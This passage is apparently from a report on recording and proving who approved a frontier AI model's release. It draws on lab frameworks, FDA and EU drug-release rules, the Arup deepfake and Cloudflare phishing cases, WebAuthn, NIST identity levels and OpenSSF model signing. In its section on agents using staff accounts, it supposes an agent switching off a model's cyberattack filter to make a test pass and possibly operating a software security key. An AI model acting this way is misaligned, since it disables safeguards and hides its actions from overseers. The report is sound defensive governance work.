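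Anthropic has strict conflict-of-interest rules for the outsiders who review its Risk Reports. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and anyone above them in the organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and those above them also can't be related to, in a relationship with or living with anyone at Anthropic. The policy has no comparable rule for the two approvers. It could hardly apply the same rule to them, because a chief executive nearly always has a financial interest in the company.

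According to IT之家, OpenAI's training guidelines say that the leaders in charge of a training run should answer for its safety case, and that this should count in their performance reviews. The head of a research department could thus run a project and also be one of its reviewers. She would be accountable for an accident but also under pressure to meet the deadline. Under a veto rule this does limited harm, since she can't approve the run by herself. Under a rule like Aldermoor's, where any three of five signatures are enough, hers might replace that of someone with no stake in the project.

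Aldermoor can deal with both problems in a register of approvers. Suppose it had this one on 4 March 2027, when three people signed the Moor-2 record:

| Office | Holder | Stand-in | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of safety research | Dorothea Frey | Her deputy, for up to 14 days | None |
| Chief security officer | Vacant since 1 March; before that, Samir Haddad | None appointed | None |
| General counsel | Joan Pritchard | None | None |
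| Head of engineering | Tomasz Bielak | None | Does not count towards the three for models his engineers built |
| Risk officer | Goh Wei Ling | A board member | None |

The auditor compares the register with the signatures of Frey, Haddad and Bielak. Only Frey's counts, because Haddad had left his post three days earlier and Bielak's engineers built Moor-2. Aldermoor would also need signatures from Pritchard and Goh before it could release the model. Bielak may still sign. The others will probably want to know that he thinks the model is ready, and they would learn even more if he refused to sign.

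The register itself then becomes a target, because someone who can edit it can make himself an approver or keep Haddad listed in his post for another week. Aldermoor therefore needs signatures on every change to the register, ideally from people who aren't on it, and an outside timestamp for each version.

### Duties to decide and duties to prove

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. It must also cover the governance practices that ensure people carry out these processes. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether the company follows its framework.

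SB 53 in effect requires a lab to have a decision process and to follow it. Aldermoor does this by publishing its 3-of-5 rule and then getting three approvals. The law doesn't explicitly require a lab to prove who decided. To prove that, Aldermoor would have to keep evidence from which a stranger could establish, years later, that three people entitled to approve the release approved these exact weights. SB 53 does create some pressure to keep such evidence, because a company that says it followed its own approval rule may have to convince the attorney general.

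OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets these rules, assigns responsibility to companies rather than people. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance in California, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for compliance with the European Union's Code of Practice. The Irish company's directors oversee the most serious risks for EU purposes, but the framework doesn't require their approval for a release. For details of how OpenAI governs deployment, it refers readers to the appendix of the Preparedness Framework that gives the decision to the chief executive or a designated person.

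Lawyers could dispute whether this reference makes the appendix part of the framework that California law requires OpenAI to follow. If it does, releasing a model without approval from the chief executive or a designated person might break the law as well as company policy. OpenAI's lawyers could respond by citing the company's announcement, which describes the Preparedness Framework as including internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026).

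The EU Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter comes closer to naming people, because signatories must allocate responsibility for overseeing, managing and monitoring the most serious risks, and for checking that this works. One accepted way is to assign the monitoring to a senior executive who doesn't also run research or product development. This arrangement addresses the problem of an approver who also runs the project, although the executive who monitors a risk need not be the one who approves the release.

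Signatories must also describe, in a report on each model, how they decided to go ahead and whether outsiders influenced the decision. Of the rules described here, this is the closest to a requirement to record who decided. But the company writes the description itself, so a regulator who doubts it would need the signatures, minutes or messages behind it.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows California's approach. An auditor under the White House accord of September 2026 could ask a lab for signed approvals, but the accord is voluntary, so she might receive only minutes and emails.

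### Outside reviewers and evaluators as witnesses

Outsiders who see the documents at the time can supply some of the missing proof. When Anthropic uses external reviewers, it sends them the Risk Report within a week of sending it to the board and the trust. It removes only what it must to comply with the law or protect its legal rights, and asks for public comments within 30 days. A reviewer who keeps the file's digest can detect whether Anthropic later substitutes a more cautious report. At least 200 employees also receive the unredacted report and could catch a substitution.

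The reviewers assess the report's reasoning and redactions, but their job does not include establishing who approved it. Anthropic must complete a full review only if the report is significantly redacted and covers a model capable enough to automate the company's own research or dramatically speed up AI progress. Since April 2026 the trust can also request a review, and it must approve the choice of reviewers.

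About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside firm to check whether it followed its main procedures, though not whether its decisions were good. This firm may be better placed to confirm the approvals. It could ask for the chief executive's and the officer's dated approvals of each Risk Report. It could verify signed records with independent timestamps itself, but if it received a folder of unsigned documents, it would have to trust that nobody had changed the contents in the months before the review.

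The evaluators who work inside OpenAI can talk to staff while they still remember who agreed to what. But Apollo Research's terms limit what it can publish from such conversations.

Aldermoor could avoid much of this difficulty by sending its outside evaluator the digest of each signed approval on the day the approvers sign it. The digest doesn't reveal the record's contents, so the lab has little reason to object, and the evaluator doesn't need to attend meetings. She could spot a backdated approval because she would never have received its digest.

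## Medicine batch release and the legal form of an electronic sign-off

Drug makers face a problem much like Aldermoor's. Somebody has to approve each batch of medicine before it goes on sale, and if patients fall ill, a regulator will want to know who approved the batch and on what evidence. The AI labs' published frameworks contain little about how an approver should sign, but drug regulators have had detailed rules on this since the 1990s. The US rules cover the form of an electronic signature, and the European ones also specify who has to sign.

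### Electronic signatures under US law

Part 11 of Title 21 of the US Code of Federal Regulations sets out when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts an electronic signature as equivalent to a handwritten one. The regulation, eCFR's *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997), counts any series of symbols that a person adopts as the legally binding equivalent of her handwritten signature, so a user name and password typed into a form can be enough. It mentions digital signatures mainly as an extra protection for systems where the people responsible for the records don't control access.

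Because the signature can be so simple, most of the protection comes from the procedures around it. A company must verify a person's identity before issuing her a signature, and it can't reassign that signature to her successor. It must also send the FDA a statement, signed by hand, that it intends its electronic signatures to be legally binding. That statement makes it hard for the company to argue later that a click on "approve" was only an acknowledgement.

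Every signed record must show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. These details must also appear on screens and printouts. In the Moor-2 record, three names stand next to the word "Approved". Tomasz Bielak could later claim that he had only checked the engineering section, and nothing in the record would show otherwise. Stating each signature's meaning would also help at OpenAI, where an advisory group recommends and the chief executive decides, because readers could tell a signed recommendation from a signed decision.

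Part 11 requires each signature to be linked to its record so that nobody can move the signature to another record "by ordinary means". This is a modest standard. A database administrator might still be able to move one, and lawyers could dispute whether the method counts as ordinary. Aldermoor's digital signatures are stronger because Frey's signature is valid only for the record she signed.

A signature that doesn't use biometrics needs at least two components, such as an identification code and a password. Someone who signs several records in one continuous session must use all of them for the first signature and, for each later one, at least one component that only she can use. If she leaves her desk with the program open, a passer-by still can't sign as her without her password.

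The company must also ensure that nobody can misuse a colleague's signature without the help of at least one other person. Suppose an IT administrator at Aldermoor knows Frey's user name and can reset her password. He could sign as Frey on his own, so Aldermoor should require a second employee for every reset. That safeguard doesn't help if Frey tells her assistant the password, because the two of them are then collaborating. Part 11 forbids this separately by allowing only the genuine owner to use a signature, and it requires written policies that hold people responsible for actions taken under their signatures.

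Finally, the computer must keep an audit trail, a time-stamped log of every entry, change and deletion. A change must not obscure the earlier entry. If someone at Aldermoor changed "40 named business customers" to "400" after the approvers had signed, the trail would show the old and new numbers and the account that made the change. The company must keep the trail at least as long as the record itself.

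### A shared account and files in the bin

FDA inspectors found few of these protections in one drug maker's laboratory. A stand-alone computer controlled an instrument that tested drugs for microbes before release. According to the FDA's letter to the company, quoted in Ofni Systems' *Warning Letter*, everyone in the quality unit shared one account, which could change and delete files. Inspectors found relevant files in the computer's recycle bin. *Data Integrity Problems as Main Topic of an FDA Warning Letter* reports that managers also hadn't reviewed a second testing system's audit trail before releasing a batch. Inspectors had already found the same violation in 2017.

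These findings don't prove that anyone faked a result. But if one of the deleted files contained a failed test, the person who released the batch might have approved the remaining results in good faith. Her signature would be valid, and the investigators couldn't tell from the log who had deleted the file, because every entry would have the same account name. Aldermoor would have the same problem if its engineers shared an account on the server where they test models. The digest of the safety report proves which report the approvers signed, but not that the report includes the test run in which Moor-2 misbehaved.

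The company promised to abolish the shared login and to give administrator rights only to IT staff outside the quality unit. This separation is sensible because the IT staff have less reason to want a particular batch to pass. They could still delete files, so the company also needs an audit trail that they can't switch off. *Current FDA's Warning Letters on IT Topics* reports that at another company, USV Limited, the FDA found shared logins and two instruments on which the audit trail wasn't running. USV therefore had no record of who had produced or changed the data from those instruments.

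Such cases still occur. On 10 April 2026 the FDA sent a warning letter to the French company Fareva Amboise for failing to ensure that only authorised staff could change important production records. *FDA Warning Letter Due to Inadequate Controls over Data Deletion* (2026) explains that these letters rely on the general manufacturing rules in Part 211. They are therefore better evidence of how companies treat the data behind an approval than of how well Part 11's signature rules work. In a February 2025 letter to Aspen Pharmacare, the FDA also asked for a complete final review of each batch and its related information before the quality unit decides, according to *FDA Warning Letter on missing Audit Trails and Raw Data Review*.

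### Europe's Qualified Person

In the European Union, a Qualified Person must certify each batch before the company can sell or export it. Every holder of a manufacturing authorisation must name at least one, and an EU directive sets the education and professional experience she needs (*Will the EU Concept of the QP spread the World?*). Under the European Commission's detailed guidance, *Annex 16* (2015), she should also know the steps she takes responsibility for and be able to prove that she has kept up her training. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, give the decision to whoever holds a certain office.

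The Qualified Person must personally ensure only three things: that the company's manufacturing authorisation permits the certification, that she has met any additional national requirements, and that the certification is recorded in a register. The company must keep the register up to date as work proceeds and available to the authorities for at least five years.

Annex 16 lists another 21 matters that she is responsible for but can delegate. Other people can check that the test results meet the specification, that the records are complete and that suppliers have been audited. One person couldn't do all this for every batch. The Commission accepts that she has to rely on the company's quality system, but she should have continuing assurance that this reliance is justified.

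If several European sites work on a batch, a Qualified Person at each one signs a confirmation that her site did its part correctly. They agree in writing who is responsible for what. One of them certifies the finished batch and must still make sure that all the necessary steps are complete. If she relies on an outside firm's audit, she needs access to the documents behind it, and she should know the result of any audit with a critical impact on quality before she certifies. A company that takes its samples outside the EU must also test random samples after import to justify continuing to rely on the foreign ones. Aldermoor could likewise repeat a few of its outside evaluator's tests from time to time.

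She may certify a batch even if something unexpected happened during production, provided that the product still meets its registered specifications, someone has thoroughly investigated the cause, and the effect on quality, safety and efficacy is negligible.

The certificate is short. It identifies the medicine, the batch and the destination countries, and carries her name, signature and the date. It also states that all stages of manufacture fully complied with the EU's manufacturing rules and the medicine's marketing authorisation. The wording of this statement is fixed, so she can't make it vaguer if she has doubts. Until she signs, the batch stays at the factory or in quarantine, and the company needs physical or electronic safeguards against shipping it early.

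The Qualified Person can also certify remotely under conditions that *EU-GMP* summarises. One condition is that only she can edit the certification function, so a colleague in the office can't complete the entry for her.

### Rules under revision

Annex 11 to the EU's manufacturing guidelines covers computer systems, including those used for remote certification, and regulators are revising it. They issued a draft in July 2025 and accepted comments until 7 October, according to *Annex 11 Draft*. Paris (2026) reports in *European GMP Regulations* that by April 2026 the drafting group had sorted about 2,900 comments but had yet to review them in detail. The European Medicines Agency's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets a target of the last quarter of 2026 for sending a final text to the Commission, in parallel with a new Annex 22 on artificial intelligence.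 Annex 22 was still a draft on 4 November 2026. A lab that wants to borrow from Annex 11 should therefore check which version is in force rather than treat the 2025 draft as law.

The European Parliament also adopted a replacement for the directive that governs the Qualified Person on 25 November 2026. Most of the replacement will apply two years after it enters into force, and the existing rules apply in the meantime (Loyens & Loeff's *EU Pharma Package Approved* (2026)).

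### The new fields in the Moor-2 record

Suppose Aldermoor draws up the Moor-2 record again with these rules in mind, this time with Joan Pritchard and Goh Wei Ling among the signers. The record keeps its digests, scope, conditions and expiry date, and gains these fields:

| New field | Entry | Model for it |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of each signature | Frey, Pritchard and Goh: approval of the release. Bielak: review of the engineering section | Part 11 |
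| Time of each signature | 8 March 2027: Bielak 09:40, Frey 11:15, Goh 14:02, Pritchard 15:30 UTC | Part 11 |
| Statement by each approver | "I have reviewed the safety report. Moor-2 meets release policy version 6, except as listed below." | Annex 16 |
| Work by others | Cyberattack tests by the outside evaluator, with the digest of her signed report | Annex 16 |
| Departures from the policy | One test stopped early after a server failure; explanation attached | Annex 16 |
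| Register | Entry 14 | Annex 16 |

Nobody can now count Bielak's signature towards the three by mistake. The separate times also show that he finished his review before the others approved.

It is harder to decide what each approver should vouch for in the statement, because Pritchard is a lawyer and can't judge the cyberattack tests herself. If each approver vouched only for her own field, Aldermoor could collect three signatures without anyone having vouched for the tests. In the European system, one Qualified Person answers for the whole batch, even when colleagues have confirmed parts of it. Aldermoor could copy this by requiring that one of the three approvals come from Frey or her deputy. An attacker or an impatient chief executive would then know to focus on those two, although he would still need two more signatures.

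### Where medicines and models differ

A regulator has already authorised the medicine, including how the company makes it and which tests it must pass. A Qualified Person compares a batch with that specification and doesn't have to decide whether the medicine is safe enough to sell.

Moor-2 has no such specification. Aldermoor's policy may require that the model give no substantial help with cyberattacks, but the lab's staff must choose the tests, decide how much help is substantial and judge whether they tried hard enough to make the model misbehave. The lab also wrote the policy and can change it. "Moor-2 meets release policy version 6" is therefore a much weaker claim than the one on a medicine's certificate, even if the signatures are equally good.

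All copies of Moor-2's weights with the same digest are identical, which is an advantage over medicines. Tablets from the same batch can differ, which is why Annex 16 has such careful rules about samples. The model's behaviour is still uncertain, because the tests cover only a tiny part of what customers will ask it to do.

Drug makers also approve far more often than AI labs, so they can check how well their reviewers perform. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a client that used an AI tool to rate the seriousness of production problems. The quality team approved each rating, and each looked plausible. The client noticed that one site's problems were never rated high risk only when it compared several months of ratings. The tool had learned from a site that made sterile products, while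 this one did packaging. Draft Annex 22 would have companies monitor some human reviewers like any other manual process. A lab that releases a few models a year has too few approvals to find such a pattern, although it could include approvals of minor updates.

The other big difference is that drug makers must keep their computer systems and records ready for FDA inspection, while AI labs face no comparable routine inspections. Inspection doesn't guarantee good behaviour, as the repeat of the 2017 violation shows. But the inspectors learned of the deleted files because an employee opened the recycle bin in front of them, and the company probably would not have mentioned those files in its own reports. An auditor at Aldermoor should therefore ask for the test server's list of accounts, audit trail and deleted files as well as the signed approvals.

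## A faked executive and a failed phishing attack: proving who approved

US drug regulators require a company to verify a person's identity before giving them an electronic signature, but they leave the method to the company, and a lot depends on that choice. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup trusted faked faces and voices on a video call, and the firm lost HK$200 million. Three employees of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, typed their passwords into a fake login page in 2022, but the attackers couldn't get in.

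### The video call at Arup

The Arup employee worked in the finance department of the Hong Kong office. In mid-January 2024 he received a message, apparently from the chief financial officer in the UK, about a secret transaction. He was suspicious until he joined a video conference with what looked like the chief financial officer and other colleagues (Fortune, 2024). Over about a week he made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, according to the South China Morning Post. The money, about US$26 million, was gone by the time the police heard of the fraud on 29 January, according to a police statement quoted by Hong Kong Free Press (2024).

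Everyone else on the call was a deepfake, an AI-generated imitation that the fraudsters had made from public video and audio, according to police cited by Business Insider India. Arup confirmed that the fraudsters used fake voices and images and said that nobody had compromised its internal systems, according to Dezeen's *Arup victim of multimillion-dollar deepfake video scam in Hong Kong*.

So the fraudsters didn't have to break into anything. Either Arup's payment controls didn't require anyone to reach the real chief financial officer by another route before the money left, or the employee got around the one that did. A call to the number in the staff directory would have exposed the fraud any day that week, but the supposed secrecy gave the employee a reason not to ask around.

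Seeing several colleagues at once may have reassured him, but the fraudsters had faked them all. Aldermoor's 3-of-5 rule could fail the same way. If the engineer who loads Moor-2 accepts approvals by video, an attacker who can fake Dorothea Frey can also fake Joan Pritchard and Goh Wei Ling in the same meeting. The rule helps only if each approver must supply something nobody can copy from a recording of her.

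### The text messages to Cloudflare

On 20 July 2022 at least 76 Cloudflare employees received text messages within one minute, some on private phones. Cloudflare's *The mechanics of a sophisticated phishing scam and how we stopped it* (2022) says the messages led to cloudflare-okta.com, an address registered less than 40 minutes earlier. The page looked just like the login page of Okta, the service Cloudflare's staff use to log in.

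Anything an employee typed into the fake page went straight to the attackers over the messaging app Telegram. Many companies also ask for a short code from a text message or an app. The fake page would ask for that code too, and the attackers could enter it on the real site before it expired.

Three employees gave away their user names and passwords. The attackers tried these on the real login page, but Cloudflare also requires each employee's own security key, a small device that proves the login with a digital signature the attackers could not imitate. Cloudflare reset the leaked credentials 47 minutes after the first employees reported the messages, which would have been too late at a company that relied on passwords and codes. The communications company Twilio was hit by a very similar attack around the same time and disclosed on 8 August that the attackers had got in.

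Cloudflare sells several of the products it praises in this account, so its praise deserves some caution. Readers don't have to rely on Cloudflare's word about the security keys, because the keys follow a public standard from which anyone can work out why the passwords weren't enough.

The two incidents are only partly comparable, because Arup's employee used his own access and a security key on his account would not have stopped the fraud. A payment system that required the chief financial officer's key to send the money would have helped.

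### Why the security keys held

Websites use such keys through WebAuthn, short for Web Authentication. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published the current version, *Web Authentication*, in August 2026. Suppose Aldermoor runs an internal site for release approvals and Frey registers her security key there.

1. The site's server sends her browser a challenge, which is a long random number, together with the site's name and her account name.
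2. Frey touches the security key and enters her PIN. The device creates a new key pair for this site alone.
3. The private key stays in the device. The browser sends the public key to the server and can add a signed statement about the type of device.
4. The server stores the public key with Frey's account.

When she returns to the site, she has to prove that she still has the device.

1. The server sends a fresh challenge.
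2. The browser passes it on to the security key, along with the address of the site that it is actually connected to.
3. The device looks for a key pair that belongs to that site. If it finds one, it waits for Frey's touch and PIN.
4. It signs a package that covers the challenge, the site's identity and two markers. "User present" means that somebody touched the device, and "user verified" means that the device checked a PIN or a fingerprint.
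5. The server checks the signature with the stored public key and makes sure that the challenge is the one it has just sent.

Suppose Frey clicks on a link to a convincing copy of the site at a slightly different address. She may well type in her password, as the three people at Cloudflare did. But the browser passes the fake address to her security key, which has no key pair for it. Showing her a challenge fetched from the real site wouldn't help the attackers, because the browser would still connect it with the fake address, and Frey couldn't override this check.

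NIST defines phishing resistance as protection that works "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant", the person logging in. Typed codes don't meet this definition because nothing ties a code to the session in which someone types it, so an impostor can pass it on. The fresh challenge guards against a different attack, in which someone records a response and replays it later.

WebAuthn's protection depends on the site's name, so an attacker who tricked a certificate authority into issuing a certificate for Aldermoor's real address might get past it. NIST considers it safer to tie the login to the specific encrypted connection, as US government identity cards do, but accepts both methods as phishing-resistant.

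The touch makes it harder for malicious software on Frey's laptop to use the key without her knowledge. The PIN protects against someone taking the key from her desk and using it. Aldermoor must explicitly require the PIN, because WebAuthn by default requests user verification only if possible. With that default, a server that doesn't check the second marker might accept a touch from anyone.

### Which keys Aldermoor should accept

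NIST's identity guidelines, SP 800-63-4, are a useful yardstick for AI labs, though they were written for US federal agencies and don't bind labs. The volume on logins, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), replaced a 2020 version and has three authentication assurance levels. NIST's *Authentication Assurance Levels* sets out what each level requires.

| | AAL1 | AAL2 | AAL3 |
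|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the right person controls the login | Basic | High | Very high |
| Phishing resistance | Not required | Recommended; the service must offer it | Required |
| A deliberate act by the user, such as a touch | Not required | Recommended | Required |
| Private key that the user can copy to other devices | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Longest time before a new login | 30 days | 24 hours | 12 hours |

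A release approval should meet AAL3. That excludes synced passkeys, which are WebAuthn keys that a cloud service copies to a person's other devices. They resist phishing as well as a security key does, and they are convenient for anyone who loses a phone. But whoever takes over the cloud account may get the keys too, and some services let users share keys with other people, as NIST's *Syncable Authenticators* points out. If Frey's approval key were on her family's tablet, Aldermoor couldn't claim that only she could use it.

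A further marker, "backup eligible", shows the server whether a device allows its key to be copied, so Aldermoor can refuse copyable keys at registration. But as NIST concedes, no setting stops a user who is determined to share her login.

### Why a login is not an approval

Suppose Frey logs in to the approvals site with her security key at 09:00, and at 11:15 a click on "approve" for Moor-2 arrives from her browser. Her security key doesn't prove that she approved Moor-2, because she used it only to log in, more than two hours before the click.

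The security key proves only that Frey was there when she logged in at 09:00. After the login, the server and her browser share a secret, usually in a cookie, so that she doesn't have to log in again for every page. They are then in a session, which NIST's *Session Management* describes as a connection between the service and the user's software. The secret shows only that the click at 11:15 came from software that had it. Frey may have clicked, or a colleague at her unlocked laptop, or an intruder who had copied the cookie.

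Aldermoor could ask Frey to touch her key again at the moment of approval, as many banks do for payments. This is better because it proves that someone with her key and PIN was present at 11:15, but it doesn't prove what that person approved. The signature in an ordinary WebAuthn response covers a random number and some technical data, but not the approval record. *Passkey Signing* (Delitz, 2026), a blog post from a company that sells login software, notes that in most systems only the application's own logs connect the touch with the document. If Frey later claims that she touched her key for a different record, Aldermoor can only answer with a log that its own staff could have edited.

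### A challenge made from the approval record

Delitz mentions a remedy that works with today's browsers. The server chooses the challenge, so it can make one from the record. A simple way for Aldermoor to do this is

challenge = SHA-256(purpose ‖ digest of the record ‖ random number)

where ‖ means joining the pieces end to end, and SHA-256 is the hash function that the lab already uses for its digests.

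1. Aldermoor freezes the text of the record, including the digests of the model, the scope and the conditions. The server computes the digest of the record, say b61d…08fe.
2. The server generates a new random number and adds the purpose, "D. Frey, approval of release". For Tomasz Bielak it would be "T. Bielak, review of the engineering section".
3. It hashes all this together and sends the result, e2c7…714b, to Frey's browser as the challenge.
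4. Frey reads the record, touches her security key and enters her PIN. The device signs the package with this challenge in it.
5. Aldermoor keeps the record, the purpose, the random number and the complete signed response.

Two years later an auditor can repeat the calculation. She computes the challenge from the record, compares it with the one in the signed response, and checks the signature with Frey's public key. If someone has edited the record, the challenges won't match. She should also check the site's address and the markers for presence and verification. Frey's touch then counts only for this record, and nobody can pass off Bielak's review as an approval.

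Without the random number, the same record would always produce the same challenge. If Frey approved Moor-2, withdrew her approval the next day and was later asked to approve the unchanged record again, someone could reuse her first response.

A dishonest server administrator could still cheat by sending Frey a challenge computed from an approval record when she logs in. She would touch her key to log in, and he would have a valid approval. The challenge is just a string of characters to her, and her security key has no screen to display the record. Aldermoor can make this harder by having her register a separate key pair for approvals, at a web address the lab uses for nothing else, and use her ordinary one for all logins. A request to use the approval key during a login should then make her suspicious. A separate key pair doesn't protect her from a page that shows one record while she signs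 another, which is how thieves deceived the signers in the later Bybit case.

The auditor also needs software that understands WebAuthn, because an ordinary document viewer can't read these responses. A proposed extension would let a security key sign a document's digest directly, using a different cryptographic key from the one for logins. Delitz writes that as of September 2026 no stable browser supported it, and the only security key maker offering an early version had marked it unfit for production. A former editor of the WebAuthn standard reports on the blog self-issued that a digital identity wallet already uses the extension. A lab that needs approvals now is probably better off with the derived challenge.

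### Enrolment: whose key is it?

None of this helps if an impostor registered the key in Frey's name on the first day.

NIST calls the check at this stage identity proofing and gives it three levels of its own. At IAL1 and IAL2, a service can check someone's identity remotely and without an employee taking part. IAL3 requires an in-person meeting with a trained employee, who records at least one biometric, such as a fingerprint. NIST designed this level partly to protect against repudiation, where someone later denies having enrolled. NIST gives changing a dam's water release rate as an example of an action for which an organisation might need to know exactly who is responsible. Releasing a model that can carry out cyberattacks seems to belong in the same category.

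IAL3 would be expensive for a website with millions of customers, but Aldermoor has only five approvers. Frey can bring her passport to a meeting with two colleagues from different departments, choose her own PIN and register her key while they watch. All three then sign a short statement recording the date and her public key. In one of W3C's examples, an employer posts a preconfigured security key to an employee and sends a temporary PIN separately. This is reasonable for ordinary staff, but whoever prepares the parcel may be able to use the key before its owner does.

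Someone could also add a second key to Frey's account later, and she would notice nothing because her own key would still work. NIST therefore requires the service to keep a record of every key on an account and to notify the owner of a new one through a separate channel. For approvers, Aldermoor could also notify the outside evaluator, in case an attacker has taken over Frey's email and phone.

### Lost keys and the help desk

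On the afternoon of a planned release, the help desk gets a video call from Frey. She says that she left her security key in a taxi, that the other approvers have signed, and that the chief executive is waiting. She asks the help desk to register her spare phone instead.

An attacker who can't defeat a security key will try to get the lab to replace it. The key's cryptography doesn't help then, because the decision is made by an employee who wants to help a senior colleague. A fake call like the one at Arup would work just as well here. NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements* accepts comparing a person's face with her identity document over live video as one way to verify her identity, but this check is only as good as the employee's ability to spot a deepfake.

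NIST's rules on account recovery give the lab a further reason to enrol its approvers in person. An attacker will target recovery if it is easier than the login. An account may have the strongest type of login, AAL3, but if the owner proved her identity only at IAL1 or IAL2, she can recover it under the weaker rules for AAL2. These can involve recovery codes she saved earlier, codes the service sends her, or help from a trusted contact. If she enrolled at IAL3, recovery requires the service to compare her with the biometric sample it took at the original meeting.

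The simplest precaution is for Frey to register two security keys at the start and keep one in a safe, so that leaving the other in a taxi doesn't require any recovery. She should still report the loss at once, and Aldermoor should disable the lost key, because NIST advises treating a lost device as stolen. If both keys are gone, she has to come in person, and two employees outside the help desk have to approve the replacement. The help desk should be technically unable to change an approver's key, so that a caller can't get one changed even if the staff believe him.

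All this could take a couple of days. Under the 3-of-5 rule, Pritchard, Goh and another eligible approver can release the model without Frey, so nobody has a good reason to rush her recovery. A lab with only one approver would be under much more pressure to make an exception.

### When an approver leaves or changes jobs

Samir Haddad's certificate stayed valid after he stopped being chief security officer. NIST requires a service to disable a login promptly once its owner is no longer eligible for it. But Haddad still works at Aldermoor and needs to log in to his computer, so the IT department has no obvious reason to disable his login. The separate approval key also helps here, because Aldermoor can disable it the day he changes roles without affecting his ordinary login.

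Somebody has to tell the approvals site, though. WebAuthn has no central list where Aldermoor could cancel a key for every service at once, so each service that accepts the key must remove it. The approvals site should check the register of approvers before each signature and refuse anyone who isn't on it. Certificates that expire within minutes, covered in the section on model signing, also limit the damage from an outdated list.

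However, Aldermoor shouldn't delete Haddad's public key, because an auditor will need it to check the releases he approved while in office. The site should keep the key, along with the dates it became valid and stopped being valid, and reject new signatures made with it.

### When an AI agent uses the account

Companies used to treat any action from an employee's logged-in session as the employee's own, though they knew a colleague or an intruder might occasionally be responsible. At AI labs, it is no longer unusual for something other than the employee to be acting, because engineers have agents that write code, run tests and change settings. If an engineer lets an agent work under his own account, the logs record everything it does under his name.

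Suppose the audit trail shows that Bielak's account switched off Moor-2's filter for cyberattack requests at 02:14. He may have done it himself, or an agent may have done it to get a test to pass, possibly at his request and possibly while he was asleep. NIST warns services not to treat an access token, which lets software act for a user, as a sign that the user is present, because the token may still work long after the user has left. That rule predates the widespread use of agents under staff accounts at AI labs, but it fits them well.

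Aldermoor can give every agent its own account and record who started it and for what task. The entry for 02:14 would then show the agent's name and that Bielak had started it at 18:05 to repair a test. He may still be responsible for the change, but nobody would mistake it for his personal decision. The approvals site should block all agent accounts. This separation works only if agents can't access employees' sessions or credentials.

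A physical touch is good evidence of a human, because a software agent can't physically touch a key. But "user present" doesn't always mean that someone touched a device. W3C allows programs on an ordinary computer to act as security keys, and an agent that controls the computer might be able to operate one. Aldermoor should therefore require the manufacturer's signed statement that the key is a separate piece of hardware. Face recognition can't replace the touch, because a laptop's camera can capture Frey's face while she is reading something else. When face recognition is used, NIST requires an additional deliberate act, such as pressing a button.

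Habit is harder to deal with. If Bielak's agents need his touch 50 times a day to open files and start jobs, he will soon give it without looking, and one of those requests could be for a release. That is another reason to keep the approval key in a drawer and take it out only for releases.

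## Signing the model: OpenSSF Model Signing and Sigstore

When Frey touches her security key, she approves a record that identifies Moor-2's weights by the digest 7c1e…a940. Moor-2 is a folder of many files, and the engineer who loads it has to get the same digest from her copy and know that the files came from Aldermoor's training system, not from an intruder. Companies that publish models have the same problem, and some now sign their models. In June 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group under the Linux Foundation, published a format for these signatures called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). Signers can combine it with Sigstore, a free service that issues short-lived certificates and logs signatures.

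### From a folder to one signature

Suppose Moor-2 is a folder containing 60 weight files, a configuration file and a tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces the model reads. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) and Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describe how a program turns such a folder into something it can sign.

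1. The program computes the digest of each file. It can process several files at once and divide very large ones into portions.
2. It lists every file's path and digest in a manifest. One line might read "weights-017, 5ac2…e90b".
3. It wraps the manifest in a statement. The format comes from in-toto, a project for recording the steps by which people make software.
4. It signs the statement and puts the statement and signature into an envelope, for which OMS uses a format called DSSE (Dead Simple Signing Envelope).
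5. It adds whatever a checker will need, such as a certificate, and saves everything as a separate file, the bundle. The model's own files don't change.

To check a model, the software verifies the signature, recomputes the digests and compares them with the manifest. In Red Hat's demonstration, someone signs a small model and then deletes its configuration file. The check fails, although the weights are intact.

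Signing each file separately would be weaker because, as Red Hat points out, people could mix and match signed files. An intruder could combine Moor-2's weights with an older model's tokenizer, and every signature would still be valid. Signing the whole model as a single block would prevent that, but anyone who needs only part of the model would have to process all of it to check the signature.

CoSAI also suggests computing a root digest from the manifest, so that other documents can refer to the model by one value. The 7c1e…a940 in the Moor-2 record is a root digest. Aldermoor has to record how it computed this digest, because the OMS software supports two families of hash functions and can hash whole files or portions of them, so identical files can produce different root digests.

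The signature protects only the files listed in the manifest. The signing software leaves out Git's files by default, which is reasonable, but an intruder could also add a file after signing. The program that loads Moor-2 should refuse any file that isn't in the manifest.

### Signing without a permanent key

A signer who uses Sigstore doesn't have to keep a private key. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends this method as the default for models.

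1. The signing program creates a new key pair. The signer logs in with Google, GitHub or Microsoft, which gives the program an identity token, a short signed statement of who has logged in.
2. The program sends the token and the public key to Sigstore's certification authority. The authority issues a certificate that connects the key to this identity and lasts just long enough to sign one model.
3. The program signs the manifest and discards the private key.
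4. Sigstore enters the signature and the certificate in a public transparency log, and returns a timestamp and a proof that the entry is there.
5. The program saves the certificate, the timestamp and the proof in the bundle.

Someone who checks the model two years later will find that the certificate has expired. They can still accept the signature, because the log's timestamp shows that the signature was made during the minutes when the certificate was valid.

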